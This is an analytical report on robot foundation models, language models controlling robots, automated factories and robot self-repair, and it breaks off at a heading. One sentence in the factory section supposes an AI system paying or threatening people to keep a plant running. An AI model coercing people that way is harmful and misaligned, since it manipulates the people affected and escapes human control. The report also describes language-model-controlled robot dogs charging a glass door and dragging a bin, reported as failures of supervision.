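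Many recent action modules, including the one Ma and colleagues built, refine random numbers into a movement. In training, the software mixes a recorded chunk *a* with a chunk of random numbers *z* to get *x* = (1 − *s*)*z* + *sa*, where *s* lies between 0 and 1. From *x*, *s* and the scene, the network learns to predict the difference *a* − *z*, which points from the noise towards the recorded movement. On the robot, the module starts with fresh random numbers and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction. Starting from noise helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the people in the recordings passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average movement would steer straight into it, while a module that starts from noise would usually pass on one side or the other.

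### What each source of data lacks

The vision-language network can learn from the internet, but the action module needs examples that pair what a robot senses with how it moves. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg reviews possible sources of these examples in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in Science Robotics.

Teleoperation gives the most precise data, because the computer records the position of every joint along with the video, but it is slow and expensive. The blogger jacobrintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, puts the price of high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour, and sometimes more than $100. Generalist also records people doing tasks with a pair of handheld grippers, which requires no robot. But a person's arm may reach places the robot's cannot, so some of the recorded movements may be useless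 to the robot.

Videos of people are far more plentiful, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of footage. But exact three-dimensional finger movements are hard to recover from a flat picture, and, as Brooks objects, video contains no record of touch. The company Figure has trained a robot to navigate using only video filmed from a person's point of view. The robot still learned the underlying control of its body from teleoperation and simulation, and navigating a room requires less precision than handling an object.

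Simulation can produce any amount of data, including motor commands. It works well for flying, walking and backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points where surfaces touch. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

Working robots avoid these problems because they record real contact with real objects. However, most industrial robots repeat the same few movements, and their owners save little of the data. General-purpose robots would produce the varied data that developers want, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg suggests starting with narrower jobs. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Its machines drop a parcel a few times an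 hour, and people help out. Ambi has also used the data to teach robots to stack parcels, a different but related skill.

### Predicting what happens next

While a VLA learns which movement to make in a given scene, a world model learns what the scene will look like a moment later, so a robot could in principle predict that a cup is about to tip. Developers can train part of a world model on ordinary video, because video shows what happened next even if nobody recorded the movements that caused it.

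Ma and colleagues compared four ways of adding such predictions to a VLA. In the simplest, developers train the vision-language network to predict the future, then remove the part that makes the prediction. In the second, extra inputs collect information about the future and pass it to the action module. In the third, a prediction network runs alongside the action module, which can use the network's intermediate results. In the fourth, a separate predictor supplies a finished description of the expected scene.

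All four designs helped slightly on average. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, the plain VLA succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time, and the four designs scored between 97.6 and 98.6. On a harder version that changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions, the plain model scored 71.8 per cent and the best design 76.2. The largest gain came when the camera moved, with the best design raising success from 48 to 60 per cent. Three of the four designs did worse than the plain model when the robot itself started from a different position. Prediction therefore makes VLAs more robust in some respects, but a robot whose success falls to 60 per cent when the camera moves still has a serious transfer problem.

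### How large the data gap is

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he says, collecting as much data for a robot model as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years, though he doesn't expect it to take that long. He thinks training on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Meanwhile, he thinks engineers should combine it with older methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to get useful robots into service and collect data from them.

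The rate of data collection has already changed. Generalist trained its April 2026 model, GEN-1, on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. That is about 57 years of data, so reaching 100,000 years would take a 1,750-fold increase, or about eleven doublings, whereas Goldberg's figures imply nearly seventeen. The two totals may not be comparable, because recordings made with handheld grippers are not teleoperation data. Collecting 100,000 years of data, or 876 million hours, by teleoperation alone would cost about $44 billion at $50 an hour. By comparison, Skild AI, one of the best-funded companies in the field, has raised nearly $1.7 billion since 2023, as Wessling (2026) reports in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*.

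But nobody knows whether robots need that much data. A VLA begins with a network trained on data from the internet, so robot data doesn't have to teach it what a plate is. Reading time is also a poor measure of what a robot can learn from an hour of movement. The estimate could even be too low. In jacobrintamaki's view, robots need more data than language models, because a word is the same every time while two cups from the same factory differ slightly in shape and wear. Variety matters as well as quantity, since data from Ambi's 22 years of sorting parcels would be little help to a robot rebuilding a gearbox.

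### What Generalist and Skild measured

Companies that collect data on this scale hope for a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training and a model's error. It often has the form *error* = *c* + *kD*^(−*b*), where *D* is the amount of data, *c* is the error that no amount of data removes, *k* is a constant, and *b* determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks. If *b* were 0.1 and *c* were zero, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving it would take about a thousand times as much. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such relationships for robot models. It pooled 198 research papers, but those papers used many different robots and tasks.

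Generalist says its models follow a scaling law. It presented GEN-0, released in November 2025, as evidence that using more data and computing power in the first, general stage of training improves a robot's later performance, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) shows a similar curve for GEN-1.5, which had been training for more than eight months. The curve tracks the model's error in predicting the next movement in recordings kept out of its training, and that error was still falling at the end.

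This is evidence that training had not reached a limit, but it doesn't show how often a robot finishes its task. Much of a typical recording shows an arm moving through empty space, and very little shows the last millimetre before a plug enters its socket. A model could get much better at the first part and hardly change at the second. Generalist also changed the model's design over the same period, so the curve combines the effects of more data, more computing and better engineering.

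The company also measured how many examples GEN-1.5 needs to learn a task. In one test, a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds was placed in the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempted the task with no further training. It succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. In another test, engineers trained the model for ten rounds on five minutes of recordings, or about 50 demonstrations per task, and success rose to 83 per cent. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of such rounds.

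Skild AI says its model S1 can learn ten-minute tasks from one video, whereas rival work covers tasks of 5 to 25 seconds. It also says that none of the long tasks were in S1's training. If a ten-minute job consisted of forty steps of 15 seconds, finishing it two times in three would require about 99 per cent success on each step, far above Generalist's 59 per cent. Skild reported an average success rate of 66 per cent, but DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that this comes from an unreleased internal benchmark, with neither the number of attempts nor a comparison to an outside model. The average can't be taken as the success rate for ten-minute jobs.

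These results and two other company claims used very different amounts of practice:

| Model | Examples of the task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | 1 hour of robot data | 99% on simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% on ten short tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes of recordings | 83% on short tasks |
| S1 (August 2026) | One video | 66% on an internal benchmark |
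| ACT-2 (2026) | A small amount of in-house data | 99.1% on folding clothes |

ACT-2 comes from the start-up Sunday, whose robots folded nine types of garment in 778 successful attempts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 466* that Sunday trained a large general model, then used a little of its own data to correct the model's remaining faults. Sunday says the improvements carried over to homes the robot hadn't seen. A critic of large-scale training would expect the opposite, but robots can handle clothes imprecisely and still succeed, and Sunday counted the successes itself.

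Learning from one demonstration could make it much cheaper to prepare a robot for each new job. The results are weaker evidence that robots can learn unfamiliar kinds of movement. Ten rounds of training changed GEN-1.5's internal numbers by less than 0.15 per cent, and its developer, Generalist, thinks that such training slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. A robot with no experience of how a bolt feels when it begins to give way may therefore lack the knowledge this training would need to build on.

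### When a language model takes the controls

General-purpose models such as Claude learn mostly from text and images, with little or no robot data. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve such models, accessed through Anthropic and four other providers, could control robots. The machines included simple balancing toys, an arm with seven joints, a robot dog (Unitree's Go2) with twelve and a humanoid (Unitree's G1) with twenty-nine. Most tests ran in simulation, but the team also tried a real Go2. Each model usually got 35 attempts at each task, and 200 at the standard arm tests.

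The models used four control interfaces, and their success depended heavily on which one they had:

| Interface | What the language model does | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each force or movement | Completed 0–5.5% of arm tasks; could not stand the humanoid up |
| Programming | Writes a controller in Python | Best models balanced the dog for nearly two seconds; could not stand the humanoid up |
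| Training | Designs and trains a new controller | Stronger models could get the dog to stand, but not the humanoid |
| Supervision | Gives commands to a trained controller | Much better arm results; simple navigation with the dog |

In the arm tests, a model received camera images and force readings after every movement and had to do jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 per cent). Newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, but usually failed later in the task. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could move a marker over the image and get a reading of what lay under it and how far away it was. Depth maps of the whole image made little difference. The models apparently had trouble locating objects, a problem that engineers can partly fix without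 making the models more intelligent.

No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though newer models kept it balanced longer if it started upright. The robot dog was easier, and Claude Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced by setting the forces itself, but it failed every trial in which the dog might start on its back.

These balance tests also did not account for the models' slowness. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time requires about 83 commands a second. A language model working without extra reasoning produces about 0.2 to 0.4, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model computed its next command. Models would have to become roughly 200 to 400 times faster to balance a real robot by sending every command themselves. They can instead write a program or use a controller that someone else has trained, either of which can run at full speed. A fixed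 arm can also wait between movements.

The most realistic arrangement is therefore for the language model to supervise a specialised controller. For the dog, a trained controller moved the legs while the language model told it which way to walk and turn. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 over eleven tests of navigation and spatial reasoning. For the arm, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than alone, though none matched MolmoAct by itself on familiar tasks. Mythos Preview fell further short of MolmoAct than two weaker models did, because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts, but each model made only 36 attempts.

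The failures on the real robot dog show why a bad supervisor can be dangerous. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. Another judged that a bin was out of the way, walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models managed a full loop of the office corridors by sight, because they lost track of where they were. This resembles the result in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), where the best language model completed 40 per cent of household delivery tasks and people completed 95 per cent.

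Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks such limits are "starting to melt away" with the newer models Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, which Berman and colleagues did not test. He bases this on recent demonstrations, but accepts that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than specialised systems. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he focuses on how fast the ability could spread. Engineers currently have to adapt a model to each type of robot. If one general model could operate any machine connected to the internet, a software update might be enough to give it control of robots already installed. Isola adds that hackers could exploit the same connection.

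### Project Fetch

General AI might also take over the job of connecting to an unfamiliar robot and writing software for it. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to get its dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote itself, and finally with nobody steering. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither dog retrieved the ball autonomously.

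Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. The team without Claude had dismissed the easiest way to connect because of incorrect information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone.

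Claude Opus 4.1, the model that the staff used, could not do the tasks alone and failed even to connect. In the follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Opus 4.7, with no help from the teams. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

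Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring it back, which people using a hand controller could do after some practice. The manufacturer's software also controlled the legs during the tasks. The nineteenfold gain over the team with Claude is therefore in ordinary programming on a robot, measured against beginners on a single day.

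How much such a gain would speed up robotics depends on how much of the development time now goes to programming. Suppose programming takes a share *f* of the time needed to develop a robot, and AI makes programming nineteen times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Development then becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/19) times as fast, which is 1.9 times if *f* is one half and 4.1 times if *f* is four-fifths. Collecting data and waiting for parts to wear out would soon take up most of the remaining time.

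### Whether general AI could bypass the data problem

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that the effect could be larger, because general AI might remove the need for much of that data. The essay notes that robotics has so far gained little from new frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. VLAs contain small vision-language networks, with 3 billion adjustable numbers in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. These networks can already recognise a cup and understand an instruction well enough, so a better one doesn't improve the robot's grip.

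General models might help in other ways once they are capable enough. They could control robots themselves, most likely by directing VLAs and simpler controllers as in Anthropic's tests. They could also help researchers overcome the weaknesses in Goldberg's sources of data by building simulations with realistic friction, working out robot movements from existing videos, or inventing a better way of training. Progress could then jump soon after the release of a new general model, and forecasts based on the trend in robot data would underestimate it.

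The argument about simulation is plausible but incomplete. Better software can't deduce a particular worn bolt's friction from general physics, because friction depends on the state of that bolt's surface. Researchers can train a robot on many simulated bolts with different friction so that it learns to cope with the variation, but someone still has to test it on real bolts, which takes real-world time. Likewise, a good model could infer a lot about force from a video of a sponge bending, but very little from one of a hand gripping a steel rod, which barely bends.

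The essay itself gives two reasons for doubt. Robots may need data that only slow work in the real world can provide. Programming agents have also become very useful in neighbouring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics, which may be a sign that data is the main obstacle. Ordinary training on ever more robot data might also succeed first, in which case help from general models would hardly matter. That would still count against the sceptics' view, because capable robots would arrive anyway.

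Clark, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws a more confident conclusion from Project Fetch. He thinks smarter general models may improve robots as a by-product, because Anthropic had made no special effort to teach its models robotics. The experiment supports this for setting up a robot and writing its software. The arm tests give weaker support, since the best model succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts, and GEN-1.5's progress came from training on physical data from the start. The case for a leap therefore rests mostly on what future models could do. Current models' poor handling of objects isn't enough to dismiss it, because the claim is that the benefit would arrive suddenly.

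### Which trends can be measured

Measuring a trend requires repeating the same test on successive systems, and few robotics tests have been used this way. The start-up Robocurve says in its Y Combinator profile that there are no well-run standard benchmarks and that laboratories test their own models. Robocurve builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in saying this, and PhAIL and RoboArena are at least partial exceptions. But PhAIL's comparison of models at its launch cannot yet show how fast they are improving.

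Berman and colleagues provide the best comparison across generations because they gave older and newer models the same tests. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, but progress was uneven. In navigation, the models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 scored about the same overall. Between the last two of these models, success at getting round invisible walls fell from 15 to 3 per cent while other skills improved. The combined score also averages very different machines and tasks, so a threefold rise doesn't mean that a model can do three times as much physical work.

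Project Fetch repeated most of its tasks, but people took part in the first round and a model worked alone in the second. Generalist continuously repeats its own measure of prediction error, but this is a poor guide to how often robots finish tasks. Its success rates can't be compared over time. They fell from 99 per cent for GEN-1 to 59 per cent for GEN-1.5, but the later tests used different tasks and far fewer examples, so the fall doesn't show that the newer model is worse. LIBERO results can be compared across years, but the plain VLA already scores near 97 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement.

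The same lack of measurements makes forecasts hard to check. In *The One Nine Thesis*, jacobrintamaki predicted that robots could handle objects in general at human speed and with 90 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but acknowledged that no existing test could rigorously confirm it. The public models on PhAIL are far below that level, though the best private ones may be closer.

Software has a more useful measure, the task horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. Researchers find it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI systems. This horizon has grown very quickly. Nobody has built an equivalent set of physical tasks, with human times and repeated trials on successive robots, so we don't have the data to tell whether robots will follow the same curve a few years later. Skild's ten minutes is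 the length of its longest demonstrated tasks, not the length at which its robots succeed half the time.

Even with such a set, task length would be a poor guide to physical difficulty. A robot can fold napkins for 24 hours, but it is repeating a task that takes a minute or two. Freeing a seized screw may take a mechanic thirty seconds and be beyond any robot. Length is a better guide in software, where longer tasks usually involve more decisions that depend on one another. A program can also run its own tests, go back to a saved version after a mistake, and try a thousand variants at once. A robot often can't undo its mistakes, and each attempt takes time on a real machine.

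A single model can be much better at programming than at controlling a robot. Clark reports that Opus 4.7 recreated a computer program in 14 hours in a test by Epoch AI and the research organisation METR, which estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. In Anthropic's robot tests, the same model had to plan a simulated dog's whole route through a long course from a map, without a camera. It had twenty practice runs and never reached the end.

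## How much of a factory runs without people today

Scripted machines can run a factory through the night without being able to free seized screws or find their own way around, as long as every part arrives in the same place. In the early 1920s, according to Assembly Magazine, engineers at A.O. Smith in Milwaukee built a plant that made a car frame every eight seconds and ran until 1958. Its 180 operators made up to 10,000 frames a day, while 2,000 people working by hand had made 3,000, so output per person rose about 37-fold. A highly automated factory is therefore weak evidence of progress in AI. To judge whether machines could do without people, it is more useful to know what the remaining workers do and how soon production would stop if they left.

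### FANUC's robot-building plants

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, uses its own robots to build more of them. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how one plant makes the parts. Robots pick raw workpieces out of jumbled bins, and automatic carts carry material between the stages. Other robots load and unload the 13 groups of machine tools that shape the parts. A large robot then holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges, and a measuring machine checks the dimensions. A conveyor takes the parts to the robot factory next door. When a camera fails to find a workpiece, the system tries again instead of stopping, which helps it run unattended for long periods. FANUC still finds visual inspection and screw inspection difficult to automate.

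Assembly is less automated than machining. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots assemble the tool changers for its machine tools, but people and robots work side by side on the spindles and share the work of assembling the heavy parts of its moulding machines. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping. In 2017 machines did about 80 per cent of the company's assembly work, according to a Bloomberg profile summarised in Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*.

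Claims about how long the plants run unattended are less consistent. Around 2019, Assembly Magazine reported up to 600 hours, or 25 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites "one estimate" that the plants build 50 robots a day and run unattended for up to 30 days, but those figures were already circulating in 2003. FANUC itself describes long unattended hours, including nights and weekends, only for machining.

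The longer figures also seem to count time without operators, not time without any people. Assembly Magazine adds that staff are there for routine maintenance and any problems. McKinsey's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* says four workers supervise each shift at one plant in Oshino. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the head of FANUC Europe said that most people in the factories worked as engineers behind the scenes and got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

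Even a plant that never broke down would eventually run out of material or storage space. Five machine tools that each take 20 minutes per part use 15 workpieces an hour. To run from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, they need 900 workpieces within reach and room for 900 finished parts. FANUC's robots reportedly stop only when no storage space remains. A company can therefore lengthen the unattended run by adding storage, without making the machines more capable.

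Smaller firms also run machines unattended, using ordinary equipment. At Fabco-Air, a Florida manufacturer of pneumatic parts, operators set up and test many jobs during the day, and the machines then run all night and all weekend, according to Machine Design. Cameras inspect the parts. If a tool breaks, the machine can shut down or keep going and set the doubtful parts aside. Operators watch from home on their phones and decide whether a fault is worth a trip to work. They may leave it until morning if the machine had only two hours of material left.

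FANUC has gone further in automating the production of simpler products. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, consolidated on one site in 2024, where machines handle everything from material supply to shipping. FANUC has also pursued full automation at its sheet-metal plant since 2000, but its current goal there is to run for long hours "with minimal staff", according to its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*.

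### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi's factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, has 11 production lines that run around the clock. New Atlas (2024) reports that the company's founder, Lei Jun, claimed that "100% of the key processes are automated". The quote does not define which processes are key.

*Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes machines that place tiny components on circuit boards and robot arms that move up to 40 boards at a time into testing equipment. Other robots reinforce the boards and fit them into phones, which then go through checks of their water resistance, appearance, power consumption, camera and screen. Software adjusts the machines as they run, for example by changing the pump pressure when the weather makes the glue thicker. People load components into the machines that fill the circuit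 boards and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment.

People also monitor the plant. TechSpot noticed a handful of them in Xiaomi's video, in a control room that Lei calls the War Room. The iF Design award entry for the factory's software, *Central Control Intelligent Operations System*, lists production operators and shop-floor operators among the intended users, although Xiaomi may use the same software in other plants. None of these accounts gives the longest time the plant has run unattended. If people have to load the components, a line can't run unattended for longer than one load lasts.

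### Why few assembly plants have followed

Phones suit this kind of automation because a factory makes millions of nearly identical ones. Other assembly plants have failed when the product varied or changed. Assembly Magazine recounts that IBM built a keyboard assembly plant in Texas in the 1980s, but its fixed tools could not handle different versions. Apple opened a highly automated Macintosh factory in 1984 and closed it in 1992, after the components had shrunk faster than the plant could adapt. General Motors planned an axle plant with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. It also closed in 1992, without ever running fully unattended.

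Enno de Boer of the consulting firm McKinsey told the magazine that removing the last 30 per cent of operators is inherently expensive. His remark predates robot foundation models, which might make it less so. A robot that adapted to new parts by itself would remove one of the main reasons these plants failed. Manufacturers are now testing humanoids and other mobile robots partly for this purpose, mostly on loading machines and carrying things to them.

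### Humanoids on the production line

One of the longest trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with humanoid robots from the American company Figure. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. In each cycle, a robot had to place three parts on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary robot arms then welded them. The trial used two humanoids, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure published its targets, which were a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99 per cent of cycles and no interventions, but not the results.

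At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about 150 seconds a cycle. Some of the gap between 150 and 84 seconds may be time the robots spent waiting for the line, so the average doesn't show whether they kept pace.

BMW broadly supports Figure's account of its humanoid robot's work. Torka, writing for the company in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says the robot helped to produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had claimed that a "fleet" of humanoids was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited job during production hours.

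The newer Figure 03 has since started a different job at Spartanburg, sorting parts from large containers into a trolley. BMW's employees still fit those parts to the cars. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) presents the work as a first demonstration and gives no success rate or speed.

Other trials have produced more useful numbers. The Bulgarian outlet Banker reports on a test of a robot from the British company Humanoid at a Siemens plant in Germany. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers Leju's Kuavo humanoid, which loads parts at the Chinese wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives figures for Aitu's robots, which handle cloth in garment factories, and for PIABOT's G2, which works in electronics and car-parts plants. The table also includes CATL's claim about plugging connectors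 into battery packs.

| Robot and task | Running time | Success | Speed | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | Over 1,250 hours | Target only: over 99% | Target only: 84 seconds a cycle | Figure |
| Humanoid's robot, moving containers | Over 8 hours | Over 90% of tasks | About 60 an hour | Apparently the test partners |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours | Above 98% | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 | Apparently Leju and ZhaoFeng |
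| CATL's humanoids, plugging in connectors | – | 99% | Human speed | CATL |
| Aitu's robots, separating fabric | – | 97%, on one type of fabric | – | Aitu |
| G2, tasks at an electronics plant | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks without an error | About 13 seconds a task | PIABOT |

The G2 result is the strongest. If that shift was typical, 2,283 successes in a row would support a success rate above 99.8 per cent. But PIABOT chose which trial to announce, and if it ran many, it could have picked the best one.

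ZhaoFeng's robots have done less work than one might expect from 1,000 hours. The company has 15 robots at 15 stations, and they completed about 60,000 parts in a year. If 1,000 hours is the total for all the robots, each ran for about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. If each ran for 1,000 hours, it averaged only about four parts an hour. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and engineers had to retrain them for oil stains and changing light. Preparation like this makes short production runs hard to automate.

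Aitu's 97 per cent comes from a harder job, because cloth slips and stretches. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots do individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people. He expects robots that can coordinate several tasks to start spreading between 2028 and 2030.

### What 98 per cent means over a shift

A robot station that runs 1,000 cycles in an eight-hour shift with a 98 per cent success rate fails about 20 times. Unless the robot recovers by itself, a person has to rescue it about once every 24 minutes. If each rescue takes three minutes, the station loses an hour of production per shift, and eight such stations would occupy one person for the whole shift. If the robots recovered from nine in ten failures by themselves, each station would need only two rescues per shift, and one person could in theory look after 80 stations.

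At 35 to 40 seconds per load, a Kuavo would complete between 720 and 820 cycles in eight hours, short of 1,000. With a 98 per cent success rate, it would fail about 15 times. A worker who kept up a pace of 15 seconds per load would load 1,920 parts in the same time.

A success rate that is useful with a person nearby may be useless in a lights-out plant if a failure stops the station until morning. At 98 per cent, the first failure comes after 50 cycles on average, or about half an hour at the Kuavo's speed. To get through 1,000 cycles without stopping on nine nights out of ten, the station would have to succeed 99.99 per cent of the time, counting errors it corrects itself as successes.

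Plants that run at night lower this requirement by making failures less disruptive. FANUC's system repeats a failed step, and Fabco-Air's machines can set bad parts aside and carry on. This kind of recovery is harder to arrange when a humanoid drops a part behind a machine or falls over in front of it.

### UBTECH's plant for building humanoids

On 12 September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, southern China, to build its Walker humanoids and wheeled Cruzr robots. Few details are public, and Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) is an AI-written summary of one article from the outlet Pandaily.

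Robots do much of the carrying. Cruzr robots with 3D cameras unload pallets, pick out parts, refill bins and move items between stations, alongside automatic carts and driverless forklifts. Automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners of about fifty kinds, and record the torque and angle of each. Assembled robots go into an automated store, then spend more than four hours in tests of their joints, walking and load carrying, followed by a visual inspection under bright lights.

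The summary gives no staff numbers and does not specify who fits the motors and joints together, who routes the cables, or who repairs a robot that fails its test. People probably do at least the cable work, but this is an inference from the trouble robots have had with flexible cables in tests. The Cruzrs supply parts to the line and specialised stations drive the screws, so on this evidence UBTECH's robots help to make more robots but do not assemble copies of themselves.

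If all 2,000 fasteners go into one robot, even a success rate of 99.9 per cent would leave an average of two bad ones in each robot. Recording the torque helps the plant find them, but a person or machine still has to remove and replace any damaged screw.

UBTECH's plans don't depend on running the factory unattended. The company aims to build one robot every ten minutes, a pace it has so far confirmed only in simulation and during the plant's very recent start-up. At that pace, the factory could build 10,000 robots, roughly its stated yearly capacity, in about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift on 208 days of the year. If the line ran overnight, the store, which holds about 100 robots, would fill in 17 hours unless robots were continually taken out for testing.

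In January 2026 UBTECH said that its latest humanoid, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. This may be why wheeled robots and fixed machines do the work at the company's Liuzhou plant, even though the plant builds Walkers.

### Jobs that people still do

People do much the same jobs in all of these plants, and machines somewhere already do part of almost every one:

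| Job | Example of people doing it | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying material | Loading components at Xiaomi | Pick raw workpieces out of bins at FANUC |
| Set-up | Preparing and testing jobs at Fabco-Air | Change the jaws that hold parts in FANUC's lathes |
| Assembly | Building spindles alongside robots at FANUC | Assemble FANUC's tool changers |
| Inspection | Checking finished razors at a Philips plant in the Netherlands | Measure parts and test finished products |
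| Clearing faults | Answering alarms at FANUC and Fabco-Air | Repeat a failed step |
| Maintenance | Routine servicing at FANUC | Clean the dies in FANUC's sheet-metal plant |
| Supervision | Watching the lines from Xiaomi's control room | Adjust settings such as glue pressure |
| Changing the process | Rearranging the equipment in FANUC's sheet-metal plant | Simulate the flow of parts at UBTECH |

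Some of these jobs are routine, and a company could probably automate them. Loading components, for example, resembles the warehouse picking that robots already do reliably. Clearing faults and doing maintenance are harder to automate because the work is different each time. Jerry Perez of FANUC's American branch told Machine Design in 2023 that nobody had yet built a system that could turn a maintenance diagram into instructions for the machine to fix itself, though he thought it feasible with enough money and programming.

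A plant with four supervisors per shift employs very few people for its output, but it still depends on them. If the supervisors and maintenance staff left, a factory able to run for 600 hours without operators would stop within 25 days, and probably much sooner, because the 600-hour figure assumes that someone will fix any machine that breaks. An AI system that paid or threatened people to keep such a plant running would need only a few of them on site, but many more to keep deliveries coming.

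### How far outsiders have checked

Most public information about dark factories comes from their owners. Xiaomi supplied the photographs in Huy Duc's article, and its figures aren't quite consistent. The claimed six seconds per phone must be the interval between finished phones, since assembling each one involves seven stages and a long series of tests. But the stated capacity of more than 10 million phones a year would require a finished phone about every three seconds.

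Visitors to FANUC have seen nearly empty factory halls. At an open house in Oshino, a writer for GE saw rows of untended machines and one worker with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. But FANUC chose the day and the route, and visitors didn't see who works there at other times, such as overnight.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that wheeled robots from the Chinese company AgiBot moved boxes in a factory for three hours during a livestream in July 2025. Livestreams are harder to edit than ordinary videos. The robots handled more than 800 boxes "per shift", but they completed two shifts during the broadcast, so a shift can't have lasted much more than an hour and a half.

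Fortune's questions to BMW were the most informative check, because BMW, as the customer, had less reason than the supplier to exaggerate. A proper audit would also count all the hours people spend in a plant, including contractors' hours and night call-outs, and the number of interventions per thousand cycles. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of FANUC's or Xiaomi's factories.

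## Whether robots can repair themselves and one another

The most automated factories still depend on people to answer alarms and service the machines. A factory without these workers would need machines that can repair themselves or one another. Researchers use "self-repair" for at least five abilities. A robot can change how it moves to reduce the effect of damage, or its material can close a cut. It can replace a flat battery or a dead module, or rebuild its body from standard parts. One robot can also repair another, which is the closest of the five to what a maintenance technician does.

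### How robots break

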